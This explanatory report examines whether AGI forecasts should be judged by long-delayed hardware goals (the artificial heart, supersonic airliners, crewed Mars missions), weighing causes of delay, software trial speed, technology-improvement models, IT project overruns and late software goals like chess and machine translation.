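# Differences between AGI and long-deferred hardware goals

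## Why AGI is compared with the artificial heart, the supersonic airliner and the Mars mission

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that could do the full range of human cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. The field of AI took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and several of its founders expected machines of human ability within about a generation, but those machines did not arrive. The question of when they might arrive drew wide attention again after 2022, when the public gained access to chatbots that run on large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next). By January 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, expected very powerful systems within two or three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI three to five years away.

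An old objection to AGI forecasts is that AGI resembles earlier technological goals that took far longer than expected. In the 1960s many engineers and officials expected a permanent artificial heart, routine supersonic passenger flight and a crewed landing on Mars within a decade or two. As of October 2026, patients still receive artificial hearts mainly as a stopgap until a donor heart is available, no airline offers supersonic flights, and nobody has set foot on Mars. Others reply that AGI is different because it is software, no authority has to certify it before it runs, AI scores on standard tests keep rising, and nobody has identified a physical barrier to it. How much these differences matter depends on why the older goals were delayed, and the reasons were quite different for each.

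### Two readings of AGI, and what makes a goal "deferred"

How AGI compares with hardware goals depends on what work AGI must do. Under the narrow reading, it does only the cognitive work that a skilled person can do through a computer, such as writing software or running a research project remotely. Under the wide reading, it does all human work, including nursing, plumbing and picking fruit. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* adopts a definition close to the wide reading, in which AGI is AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. Software alone could not meet that definition. It would need robots, which are hardware that wears out and can injure people nearby. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist with fifty years in AI, predicts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that the hands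 of deployable robots will still be pathetic compared with human hands after 2036. The claim that AGI is software is therefore false under the wide reading. In this report, "AGI" without qualification refers to the narrow reading.

A deferred goal is a technical goal whose expected date keeps moving later. In the extreme case, the date moves a year later every year, so the expected wait never gets shorter. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects technology executives of giving dates like this, with the breakthrough "always the same amount of time away". The commenter gives the example of Elon Musk, who said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that full self-driving was about a year away.

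The artificial heart is also a long-deferred goal. In 1964 the US National Institutes of Health set out to put one into a human by the end of the decade. Masarone, Gravino and colleagues wrote in *The Total Artificial Heart* (2025) that a device able to replace the heart indefinitely might appear within the next ten years.

A reference class is a group of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will turn out, and the base rate is how often the outcome in question occurred within that group. Most of the disagreement is over which class AGI belongs in. It could belong with the late hardware projects, or with computing, where the doubling of chip density known as Moore's law ran for about fifty years, far longer than early observers expected. Someone who wants to take AGI out of a class points to a disanalogy, a difference between two cases, which is relevant only if it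 bears on what caused the delay. For example, an artificial heart has metal and plastic parts and AGI has none. This difference is relevant because blood clots on metal and plastic, and clotting is one reason the heart is late. Concorde was the joint project of two governments, while private companies are doing most of the work on AGI, but that difference matters only if government ownership contributed to the supersonic airliner's failure.

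### Who draws the comparison, and who rejects it

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018), in *We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals*, published a list, begun by the blogger Mark Palko, of goals that proved far harder than people expected around 1970. Palko listed the war on cancer, fusion reactors, artificial intelligence and artificial hearts. He wanted evidence from the period itself, and for AI and the heart he relied on predictions by researchers in those fields. Gelman left out rockets to Mars because plenty of people had doubted them all along. This is a fair objection to including Mars among the three hardware cases, since a goal that most people thought distant is hardly a failed forecast, though Mars missions did have official target dates.

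Brooks has scored AI, self-driving cars and human space flight side by side every January since he made dated predictions about all three in 2018. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) explains that he did so because hype had led the press and public to think many things were imminent, from the end of truck driving as a job to a haven for humans on Mars. By his own count his dates have been slightly too optimistic, though many readers found them gloomy. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks also compares human-level intelligence with the Moon as people saw it two hundred years ago, when nobody knew enough about chemical fuels and gravity to say whether a rocket could get there. His point is that we cannot estimate how hard something is when we do not know what technology it will take. *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* argues more bluntly that fusion should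 come first because physicists at least have the laws and a blueprint.

One reader of that fusion post rejected the comparison, claiming that experts keep underestimating how long fusion will take and overestimating how long AI progress will take. The author replied that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage. Both are partly right, because forecasts of AGI as a whole have been too early, while forecasts of particular AI skills have often been too late.

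The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the comparison for a different reason. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a feedback loop, after which today's judgements about what it cannot do will no longer hold. This is a real difference, since no artificial heart or airliner ever helped design its successor, but the loop may not start.

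*But AI is Different*, an AI Policy Takes newsletter essay about AI risk rather than when AI will arrive, criticizes arguments that AI differs from its precedents as "disanalogy on demand". The future system is so loosely specified that its defenders can always find another difference, so no precedent ever counts. I think most readers would agree that the essay is too sweeping if it rules out every appeal to difference. A commenter made a reasonable distinction: history is a good guide to how fast a technology spreads through an economy, but a poor one to whether AI will automate all cognitive work, because electricity and television never had a mechanism for doing so. The essay's objection still deserves an answer, which is to establish what made the old goals late before looking for differences.

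### The argument in three steps

Put that way, the case for setting the hardware goals aside runs as follows.

1. The hardware goals were late because of some cause, C.
2. AGI lacks C.
3. No other cause takes C's place in AGI's case.

Therefore the lateness of the hardware goals does not carry over to AGI.

C is a placeholder, and the same C may not fit all three goals, so the argument has to be made separately for each. If it succeeds for the artificial heart, the heart is no longer evidence about when AGI will arrive. That removes a reason to expect AGI late, but forecasting its date still requires other evidence.

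Step 1 fails when someone misdiagnoses the delay, most often by saying "it was hardware", which doesn't explain why the delay happened. Step 2 fails when AGI turns out to share the cause, and Palko and Gelman supply a good candidate. In every case on their list, Gelman writes, a run of success led people to think they were at the beginning or middle of a long upward ramp when they were near its end. Forecasters can make the same mistake about software, and AI has had such a run of success.

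The best-known reply disputes step 3 by pointing to the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from about 2023, argues that some problems, including self-driving cars, curing cancer and AGI, "only reveal themselves gradually". A car must be able to keep its lane before engineers can send it out to meet windblown rubbish, and it must cope with rubbish before it can cover enough miles to meet fire crews. Each success leads to the next difficulty, so the estimate of the whole job grows as the work advances. Someone who holds this view can accept that AGI needs no titanium, runway or launch window and still expect it to arrive late. The essay's description of AI as good only at tasks of a few minutes is out of date, but its claim about sequence does not depend on that description.

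### The artificial heart: a pump that the body will not tolerate for long

A total artificial heart replaces both ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, along with all four valves. Engineers solved the pumping long ago. On 4 April 1969 Domingo Liotta and Denton Cooley put such a device into a dying man in Houston, and it kept him alive for about 64 hours until a transplant, as Masarone and colleagues recount. Read literally, the American target had been met with months to spare, but people wanted a heart that the patient could keep, and that goal slipped. In 1982 surgeons in Utah implanted the Jarvik 7 as a permanent replacement in Barney Clark, who lived 112 days. Four more patients received it as a permanent replacement. Bill Schroeder lived longest, 620 days, and had four strokes.

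Clotting is the most stubborn obstacle, partly because artificial hearts also cause bleeding. *Why Total Artificial Hearts Fail* (Fuchs and Kadio, 2026) traces both problems to the contact between blood and machine. Blood clots on polyurethane and on mechanical valves, so patients take blood thinners. Pumps also shear the blood. Shear stress at the wall of a healthy large artery is 14 to 36 dynes per square centimetre, but it peaks at 100 to 500 in pulsing devices such as the Jarvik 7 and its descendant, the SynCardia heart. High shear unfolds von Willebrand factor, a long-chain protein that helps blood to clot. An enzyme then cuts the exposed chains, and patients who lose the long chains bleed. Doctors know this damage best from assist devices, smaller pumps that help a failing heart and often shear the blood harder. Raising the dose of blood thinner makes the bleeding worse and lowering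 it brings back the clots, so no dose solves both problems.

Engineers have made some progress on this problem. The Aeson heart, made by the French company Carmat, brings blood into contact with treated cattle tissue and keeps shear low in nearly all of the flow. Researchers found no change in the protein in its first ten recipients, over a combined 2,087 days of support. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the problem comes from particular surfaces and flows, which designers can change.

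In artificial hearts, infection and power supply are the same problem. Every artificial heart on the market draws power through a line that crosses the skin, and the opening never closes. Bacteria form colonies called biofilms along the line, and antibiotics fail to clear them. Masarone and colleagues report rates of 27% for line infections among SynCardia patients and 20 to 50% for body-wide infections. The obvious solution is to send energy through intact skin to a receiver and battery inside the chest. Four research groups began work on such hearts in 1988, but no current device uses the method.

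The AbioCor, an earlier artificial heart that took some thirty years of research, had no line through the skin. Its internal battery ran for up to 30 minutes and an external one for about four hours. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2006. Eliminating the line removed one cause of delay, but the device later left the market because clots formed on struts inside it and caused strokes, and because the blood flow on its two sides fell out of balance.

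An artificial heart also has to be durable, since a heart beating 70 times a minute beats about 37 million times a year. *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications* describes 47 people who spent more than a year on a SynCardia heart. Of these, 72% went on to a transplant, the device failed in 10%, and two people died when a membrane ruptured. A natural heart also adjusts its output from beat to beat and releases hormones that help regulate the circulation. The pressure sensors in the Aeson artificial heart restore some of that adjustment, but no device restores the hormones.

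Regulation explains some of the delay for the temporary artificial heart. The SynCardia heart closely resembles the Jarvik 7, but the FDA approved it only in 2004, 22 years after Clark's operation, and only as a bridge to transplant. Part of that delay came from the first manufacturer's failure to meet FDA standards, which ended production in 1990. For the permanent heart, approval looks like a minor cause of delay. The FDA approved the AbioCor, but the device failed in patients, and the agency has not been holding back a permanent heart that works.

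The SynCardia heart is still the only artificial heart with US approval, and surgeons have implanted more than 2,100. Picard Medical (2026), SynCardia's parent company, reported in March that a 29-year-old had received a donor heart after 1,636 days on the device, and that the longest-supported patient had passed eight years. Typical results are much worse. Masarone and colleagues cite twelve-month survival of 42% in a pooled analysis of 299 patients and 34% in a single hospital's series of 196. Among transplant recipients, 85 to 90% are alive after a year, though Fuchs and Kadio caution that the two groups differ in how ill they are to begin with. The device can replace a heart for years in some patients, but not yet reliably.

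Newer designs are at an early stage. Europe approved the Aeson in 2020 as a bridge to transplant. The BiVACOR, a titanium device whose single moving part floats in a magnetic field, remains investigational. A handful of patients in an early US study first received it in 2024. An Australian later lived with it for 100 days before his transplant, according to Gesund.at's *Drei Monate mit Titanherz überlebt* (2025). In June Picard Medical (2026) announced three short animal implants of the Emperor, which it hopes to develop into a fully implantable heart. The FDA has not approved the Emperor, and the company's report of three successful animal operations is little evidence of how the device would perform in a human after five years.

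### The supersonic airliner: a goal that two airlines met and gave up

Supersonic passenger flight is an unusual example of a deferred goal because it has already been achieved. Concorde, built jointly by British and French manufacturers, carried paying passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. An UnHerd article about Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, lists it with thalidomide, asbestos and leaded petrol among technologies that the world has banished. Concorde is an odd fit for that list, because governments restricted where it could fly at supersonic speed but never banned it, and its owners retired it.

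Concorde's main problem was fuel. An aircraft burns more fuel per kilometre if it is heavier, and less if it has more efficient engines or a higher ratio of lift to drag. Above the speed of sound, shock waves add drag and lower that ratio. At cruising speed, Concorde's ratio was a little over 7, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747. Its engines were very efficient at Mach 2, which made up for part of the loss, but it still burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747. Concorde's full tanks held nearly a tonne of fuel for each of its hundred or so seats, enough to cross the Atlantic but not the Pacific. The oil price rose sharply in 1973, three years before Concorde's first commercial flight.

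The second cause was noise. When an aircraft flies faster than sound, its pressure waves pile up into a shock that trails behind it in a cone. The shock reaches the ground as a bang along the whole supersonic route, not only where the aircraft breaks the sound barrier, and people hear it across a strip tens of kilometres wide. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land. Concorde therefore could not fly at its working speed on routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which might have had enough passengers to fill a fleet.

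The two causes reinforced each other. In the 1960s the FAA had expected airlines to want about 500 supersonic aircraft by 1990, and more than a dozen airlines held options on Concorde. Those options lapsed because fuel was expensive and few routes were permitted. Congress had already stopped funding the American rival in 1971. Only 14 Concordes entered service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France, so the manufacturers could not spread the cost of development over many aircraft or learn from a second generation. A crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people, demand fell after 2001, and maintenance grew more expensive. Both airlines stopped flying Concorde in 2003.

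Since then, supersonic passenger travel has become a deferred goal. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, first planned to carry passengers in 2023, but by 2025 it was aiming for the end of the decade. Its small test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land, and that October NASA first flew the X-59, an experimental aircraft whose long nose should soften the sonic boom to a thump. These steps address noise and regulation, but drag at supersonic speeds still makes flights burn a lot of fuel, and an airline still has to find enough people willing to pay for it.

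### The Mars mission: a goal that nobody has paid for

The target date for landing people on Mars has moved back repeatedly. In August 1969, weeks after the first Moon landing, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented a plan to land people there in 1982, which President Nixon did not adopt. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush set a target of 2019, but Congress balked at the estimated cost of around 500 billion dollars. In 2010 President Obama spoke of sending astronauts to orbit Mars by the mid-2030s, with a landing to follow. The distance D(t) − t between the target date and the year it was announced went from 13 years to 29 to about 25. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at more than 4% in 1966 and has lately been less than half of one percent. A programme that needs twenty years of steady funding has to keep it through several presidencies and many more budgets, and no Mars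 programme has done so.

A crewed Mars mission also has unsolved engineering problems. The planet's atmosphere, with a surface pressure under 1% of Earth's, is thick enough to heat an arriving spacecraft but too thin to stop a heavy one. The heaviest object landed there so far is a rover of about one tonne, while plans for a crew call for landers that can deliver twenty tonnes or more. Parachutes do not scale to that mass. The likely solution is to fire rocket engines into the oncoming air at supersonic speed, as SpaceX's Falcon 9 boosters do in Earth's thin upper atmosphere, but nobody has done this at Mars.

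Life support on a Mars mission has to run for the whole trip, about two and a half years, with no deliveries. Crews on the International Space Station recycle nearly all of their water, but they also receive regular cargo and can be home within hours if something breaks. A crew on the way to Mars could not get home that quickly. Equipment that works well enough in orbit may therefore fall well short on a Mars mission, and testing it fully would take a very long time.

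Launch windows also delay Mars missions, but not the artificial heart or the supersonic airliner. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient journey about once every 26 months, so a team that misses a window or loses a spacecraft waits more than two years to try again, and five attempts take about a decade.

Rockets for a Mars mission have improved somewhat, but there has been hardly any progress on the rest of what the mission needs. SpaceX is developing Starship, a very large reusable rocket, with the stated purpose of reaching Mars. Brooks noted on 1 January 2026 that Starship had still not gone into orbit, eight years after his first predictions about it, and that his predictions for the company had been too optimistic. *5 Fantastic Technologies That We Still Don't Have* (2025), published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes humanity as being as far from space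 settlements as ever. That understates the progress on rockets but is about right for everything a crew would need after landing. No crew will fly in the next launch window, which opens around the end of 2026.

### What "hardware-bound" hides

The table sets the causes against the cases.

| Cause of delay | Artificial heart | Supersonic airliner | Mars mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved technical problem | Main cause: clotting with bleeding, infection along the power line, wear | Minor for flight itself; a quiet boom is unproven at airliner size | Serious: landing twenty tonnes, life support for over two years |
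| Running cost and demand | Minor; patients need it badly | Main cause: about three times a 747's fuel per passenger | No paying customer |
| Official permission | Slowed the stopgap device; did not stop the AbioCor | Serious: US overland ban from 1973 | Minor so far |
| Public money and politics | Minor; decades of federal funding | Mixed: Congress dropped the US project, Britain and France paid for theirs | Main cause: no programme outlasted its backers |
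| Slow trial and error | Animals first, then a few very ill patients | Few aircraft, no second generation | One launch window every 26 months |
| Position in 2026 | Bridge to transplant; fully implantable designs still in animals | None in service since 2003; test aircraft flying | No crewed attempt under way |

"Hardware-bound" covers three different situations here. Nobody yet knows how to build an artificial heart that most patients could keep for life. Engineers did know how to build a supersonic airliner, but customers and governments didn't want it enough to accept its fuel use and noise. Nobody has paid for a serious attempt at a Mars mission, so the engineering problems remain mostly untouched.

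Being hardware explains less of these goals' delay than one might think, since the Falcon 9 is also hardware and its use grew quickly. The rocket had flown 46 times when Brooks made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, a growth rate of about 38% a year, which surprised him. It had customers, though about half of the launches were for SpaceX itself.

Showing that AGI differs from all three precedents therefore requires a separate argument for each. The relevant differences from the supersonic airliner are demand and the absence of anything like the ban on overland supersonic flight. The difference from the Mars mission is funding that does not depend on the next election. There is a fair case that AGI has both the demand and the funding, since people already pay for its predecessors and private companies fund most of the work.

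The artificial heart fits the contrast between AGI and hardware goals least well. Its makers had urgent demand, decades of funding and a pump that worked in 1969, but they met the worst problems only after patients had lived on the device long enough to develop them. Neither materials nor FDA regulation fully explains this pattern, and Second Thoughts describes a similar one for self-driving cars.

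## Software and the speed of trial and error

Doctors learned what was wrong with the AbioCor artificial heart only by waiting while patients lived with it, whereas a programmer can run a faulty program in the morning and a corrected one in the afternoon. Most people who set AGI apart because it is software have this contrast in mind. But the statement "it is software" combines four separate claims, each about a different cause of delay that software avoids.

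- A design-and-test cycle is short. That removes the long wait between one attempt and the next, which slows both Mars missions and artificial hearts.
- A failed trial is cheap and kills nobody. That removes much of the caution that makes heart designers start with animals and move on to a few very ill patients.
- Many trials run in parallel. That removes the queue for a launch window or a suitable patient.
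- A finished copy costs almost nothing. That removes the trouble Concorde's makers had in spreading the cost of development over 14 aircraft.

At most, these claims show that people can search faster for the answer to an unsolved technical problem. How much that helps depends on the problem.

### Trials in ten years

Launch windows to Mars open every 26 months, which allows four or five attempts in ten years. An uncrewed lander arrives within a year, and its makers can apply what they learn before the next window. A crewed mission lasts about 30 months, so a team that waited for each crew to return before sending another would have to skip every second window and could launch only three crews in ten years.

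Artificial hearts have an even slower cycle. The AbioCor went into its first patient in 2001 and won US approval in 2006, and the Aeson took from 2013 to 2020 to get from its first patient to European approval. Ten years is therefore enough for one or two cycles of implanting a new design and following up the patients. Engineers can wear out a pump's membranes early by running it fast on a test bench, but they cannot make an infection develop sooner in a patient.

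AI developers release models far more often. Between March 2023 and August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5. The average gap was just under five months. At that pace, OpenAI alone would release about 25 models in ten years, and it has several rivals.

A stricter count, which includes only large increases in the computing power used for pretraining, gives a much lower number. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and much of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came from putting far more computing power into it. OpenAI made such increases with GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4.5 in early 2025. They came about two years apart on average, so a decade would include about five, roughly the same as the number of Mars launch windows.

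| Trial | Time per cycle | Cycles in ten years | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars landing attempt | 26 months | 4 or 5 | The orbits of Earth and Mars |
| New artificial heart, first patient to approval | 5 to 7 years | 1 or 2 | Following up patients |
| Big step in pretraining, one developer | About 2 years | About 5 | Money, chips and data centres |
| Model release, one developer | About 5 months | About 25 | The developer's own schedule |

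The resemblance between the Mars and pretraining rows is partly superficial. A Mars mission has to wait for a launch window, while a developer can start another large run whenever it has the chips and the money. AI performance also rises with training compute along fairly regular curves, known as scaling laws, so a team can test an idea on many small models at once and estimate how a large one would behave. Animal implants are a much poorer guide to how an artificial heart will work in a person.

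However, AI may face a version of the heart's follow-up problem. A computer can check the answer to a maths problem in seconds, but finding out whether a system can run a research project for a year may take most of a year, even if it thinks quickly, because experiments take time and colleagues take days to reply. Test cycles could therefore get longer as AI systems come closer to doing the work that defines AGI.

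### Why information technology improves faster

Some hardware also improves quickly. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) compared information technology with energy technology over more than a century. It tracked functions, such as storing energy, rather than particular devices, so lead-acid and lithium batteries could appear on the same curve. Both kinds of technology improved roughly exponentially, information technology by 19 to 37% a year and energy technology by 3 to 13%. Calculations per second grew by about 37% a year from 1890 to 2004, while the energy that a kilogram of battery can store grew by about 3% a year from 1884 to 2005. At those rates, calculating speed grows 23-fold in ten years, and battery storage per kilogram grows 1.3-fold.

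The gap existed in every period with data, going back to the telegraph, so the age of the two fields does not explain it. Koh and Magee prefer to explain it by modularity, the degree to which engineers can improve one part without redesigning the others. Information devices handle so little power that engineers can join parts without worrying much about losses and side effects. In an engine, a change to one part tends to force changes in its neighbours. They present this as a possible explanation and have not ruled out others, such as differences in demand.

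This research supports the software claim indirectly, because it measured the computing hardware on which AI depends. AI developers benefit from inputs that improve quickly, while the designers of a fully implantable heart rely on batteries, which improve slowly. But calculating speed grew exponentially throughout the decades in which forecasts of AGI kept failing, so a fast-improving input is not enough to predict when a goal will be met.

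AI models are also less modular than the computers they run on. A neural network stores all its abilities in one large set of numbers, so retraining it to fix one ability can damage another. Supporting work, such as collecting data, designing chips and writing tests, is much easier to divide up.

Koh and Magee found that one measure, the engine power that a dollar buys, had barely risen in 60 years, perhaps because makers had to use their gains for fuel efficiency, quieter running and cleaner exhaust instead. Something similar could happen to AI if making systems dependable takes a growing share of developers' effort.

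### What one more trial is worth

If AI developers get a thousand times as many trials as rocket engineers, it would help to know how much the extra trials improve a technology. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2011) uses a simple model to answer this question.

In a simple model of trial and error, a technology has a single part whose cost lies between 0 and 1. On each attempt, engineers draw a new cost uniformly at random from that range and keep it only if it is lower. When the current cost is c, the chance of beating it is also c, and a successful draw halves the cost on average, so the cost falls by about c²/2 per attempt. Successes become rarer as the cost falls, although each one still halves the cost on average. After t attempts the cost is roughly proportional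 to 1/t, so doubling the number of attempts roughly halves it.

Now suppose that changing one part also changes the costs of others, so that each attempt redraws d parts together. Engineers accept the change only if the total for all d parts falls. All the draws have to turn out well at once, which becomes very unlikely as d grows. The cost after t attempts then follows

c(t) ∝ t^(−α), with α = 1/(γd*).

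Here γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part, and d* is the complexity of the design. If every part affects the same number of parts, d, then d* equals d. In real designs the number varies. A part can improve when engineers redesign it or another part that affects it, and its easiest route to improvement is the redesign that disturbs the fewest parts. The part whose easiest route disturbs the most parts determines d*. A single part that can't be improved without disturbing many others can therefore limit how fast the whole technology improves.

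By this formula, halving the cost takes 2^(γd*) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if γd* is 1, eight times as many if it is 3, and about a thousand times as many if it is 10. A value of 3 matches a common finding that costs fall about 20% with each doubling of output. If an AI developer got 2,000 times as many attempts as a Mars programme, the extra attempts would cut costs 2,000-fold for a simple design with a γd* of 1, about 13-fold if γd* were 3, and only about twofold for a design with a γd* of 10, whose parts depend heavily on one another.

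The total number of parts does not appear in the exponent, so in this model a technology does not improve slowly just because it is large. This is encouraging for AI, whose models contain billions or trillions of numbers, but the simulations of uneven designs are less so. When one part is much more entangled than the rest, the easy parts improve first and the total falls quickly. The entangled part then makes up a growing share of what remains, and the total stays flat for long periods, with occasional large drops. Steady early progress is therefore weak evidence that no such part exists.

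McNerney and colleagues wrote about cost but note that their model works for any measure that adds up across the parts. An AI system's error rate might roughly qualify. But nobody has measured d* or γ for AI, and the model assumes that engineers try changes at random. AI researchers choose their experiments, and training adjusts all of a network's numbers to reduce its errors, which is far more efficient than guessing. AI systems that help with research could also raise the number of attempts. The model is most useful for showing that the number of trials means little without some idea of how much the problem's parts depend on one another.

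### Small units and large ones

Making many copies of something also teaches its makers how to improve it. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies ranging from small devices to nuclear power stations. It calls a technology granular if its units are small, cheap and numerous, and lumpy if they are large, expensive and few. Granular technologies had higher learning rates, meaning their costs fell by a larger percentage each time total output doubled. Unit size accounted for about a third of the variation in learning rates, and the pattern held after the savings from building bigger units were removed. Technologies with cheaper units also spread faster from 1% to 50% of their market, though unit cost explained only 22% of the variation in speed.

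Large projects can still have this advantage if they consist of small units. In data on 350 electricity projects, the risk of cost overruns tended to rise with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and other thermal plants but to fall for wind and solar, because a larger solar farm is mostly more of the same panels. The costs of nuclear power rose with experience.

A copy of an AI model is about as granular as a product can be, and its developer can collect examples of failures from millions of users, so AI in use has the learning advantages of solar panels. Training the model is lumpy and carries some of the risks of building a power station, because a run occupies a large data centre for months and, by Amodei's projection, could cost about ten billion dollars.

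Wilson and colleagues also list conditions that limit the advantage. Cars are fairly granular, but they spread slowly because they needed roads and changes in how people lived. Firms may likewise have to reorganise before they can use AI for much of their work. Small units also cannot always replace a large one. For example, e-bikes cannot replace an aircraft for crossing the Atlantic. It is an open question whether many copies of a limited AI system can together do a job that one copy cannot.

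### IT projects that run far over budget

The research on improvement rates shows that information technology (IT) gets better quickly, but not that particular software projects finish on time. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that organisations completed between 2002 and 2014, at a total cost of 56.5 billion dollars. About half came from US government agencies and the rest from firms. The researchers had both an estimated and an actual cost for 4,677 of them.

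The median project cost exactly what its managers had estimated, but the average project cost 1.8 times the estimate because of a small number of extreme cases. More than one in ten projects, 495 in all, cost over twice the estimate. The worst was a workflow project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

The overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the fitted curve implies that about one in twenty cost more than 20 times the estimate, and the largest actual overruns were even worse than the curve predicts. Overruns did not shrink over the 13 years of data, so the industry showed no sign of learning to avoid them.

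Schedules are more relevant to the date of AGI than costs, and the researchers had schedules for 962 projects. The schedule overruns also follow a power law, with a thinner tail than the cost overruns. For projects that finished more than 8% late, the fitted curve implies that about a quarter took more than twice as long as planned and about one in twenty took more than four times as long. Actual overruns are probably worse, because the data leave out abandoned projects and only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached agreed to take part.

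Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the extreme cases to dependencies between components. They simulated a system of 300 components, half with no links to others and one linked to 75. In each run, a random component goes over budget and passes its overrun on to everything that depends on it. Over 5,000 runs, the simulated overruns also followed a power law. The result depends partly on the researchers' choice to include heavily linked components, but it fits McNerney and colleagues' lesson that entanglement matters more than size.

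Troubled projects also tend to look healthy for a long time. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (2013) studied an earlier sample of 1,471 IT projects and found that one in six went over budget by 200% on average and over schedule by almost 70%. CIO Insight's *'Black Swan' IT Projects Can Sink Enterprises*, a trade-press account of this research, reports that the problems generally appeared towards the end and surprised managers.

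Software looks worse still when compared with other kinds of project. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), a study of 23 project types, found that cost overruns in IT had the fattest tail, so fat that they have no stable average. Percival, who summarises the study in a newsletter on government, reports that only 41% of IT projects went over budget, against 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games. But the 18% of IT projects that overran by more than half did so by 453% on average.

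These IT projects are poor precedents for AI research in some ways. A new payroll system has to fit the company's own rules and old databases, and the 2025 study suggests that such one-off design is one cause of the extreme cases. By contrast, a developer training its tenth language model repeats much of what it did for the ninth. But the managers of a payroll project know roughly how to build the system, which nobody knows about AGI. There is therefore little reason to expect AGI forecasts to be more accurate than IT schedules.

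### Three software goals that came late

Software research has also had deferred goals. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted, in a talk written with Allen Newell, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997, forty years after the forecast. Researchers had plenty of trials in the meantime, since they could test a chess program in an evening and held regular tournaments for programs from 1970.

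They mainly lacked computing speed. A program has to consider its own moves, the replies, the replies to those, and so on, and looking ahead one more move by either player takes roughly six times as much computing. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second with the help of 480 special-purpose chips. At Koh and Magee's rate of 37% a year, calculating speed grows more than 250,000-fold in forty years. Better programming helped a great deal, but no amount of quick testing on a 1957 machine would have made up that difference.

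In January 1954, researchers at Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, then forecast that machine translation in important fields might be achieved within three to five years. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and funding collapsed.

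Machine translation arrived in stages. A Canadian system began translating weather bulletins, which use few words and simple sentences, in 1977. Google began offering free translation of general text in 2006, and it was good enough to convey the gist. The quality improved sharply in 2016, when Google switched to neural networks. Depending on which stage counts as meeting the forecast, machine translation was two to six decades late. Rules written by hand had failed because the meaning of words depends on context and on knowledge of the world. Researchers needed large collections of text translated by humans, such as the English and French records of the Canadian parliament, and computers fast enough to learn from them.

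Forecasts of speech recognition were also too early. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that several organisations would gladly agree to build a recogniser for 2,000 words of clear dictation within five years. In 1976 a program at Carnegie Mellon University recognised sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, but only if they followed a restricted grammar. Software that let ordinary users dictate continuous speech with a large vocabulary went on sale in 1997, about 32 years after that five-year period ended. Recognising casual conversation took longer, and in 2016 Microsoft claimed to match professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone calls. The missing pieces were statistical methods that learn from recordings, many hours of transcribed speech, and fast, cheap processors.

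Developers could test all three programs quickly, fail without doing harm, and copy the programs easily, yet all three goals were reached decades late. Each had to wait for inputs that trial and error on the program could not provide, chiefly computing power and, for translation and speech, data. This is evidence against the view that software goals arrive soon because software is easy to test. Unlike the artificial heart, however, all three goals were reached once the inputs were available, and the results now run on ordinary phones. Driving automation is a more recent software goal that has taken far longer than its developers promised.

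A defender of short AGI timelines could reply that the inputs are now available. Developers have vastly more computing power and text than anyone had in 1997, and the same general methods now handle translation, speech and much else. This is a strong argument about the known inputs, but Simon did not know in 1957 that chess would need 200 million positions a second, and people forecasting AGI today may be equally unaware of something it needs.

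### Which claims hold, and for which AGI

Under the narrow definition of AGI, which excludes physical work, all four claims are at least partly true. The claim about free copies holds up best. Running a model takes chips and electricity, but a developer can duplicate a finished one for almost nothing, which is enough to remove the small-fleet problem that hurt Concorde. Developers can run many trials in parallel with small models, but even a rich developer can afford few runs at the largest scale. Trial cycles are short wherever someone can check the result quickly, and longer for work that takes months.

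The claim that failure is cheap in software needs the most qualification. A failed small experiment costs little and hurts nobody, but a failed run at the largest scale could waste billions of dollars. Once a developer connects a system to other people's computers or bank accounts, its mistakes can do real damage. These risks are still much less severe than those facing a cardiac patient or a Mars crew, who may die if a trial fails.

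These advantages make Mars launch windows and Concorde's small fleet poor comparisons for AGI. The artificial heart is more relevant because some of its problems appeared only after long use. Fast testing can uncover problems like these only if the tests can reproduce long use.

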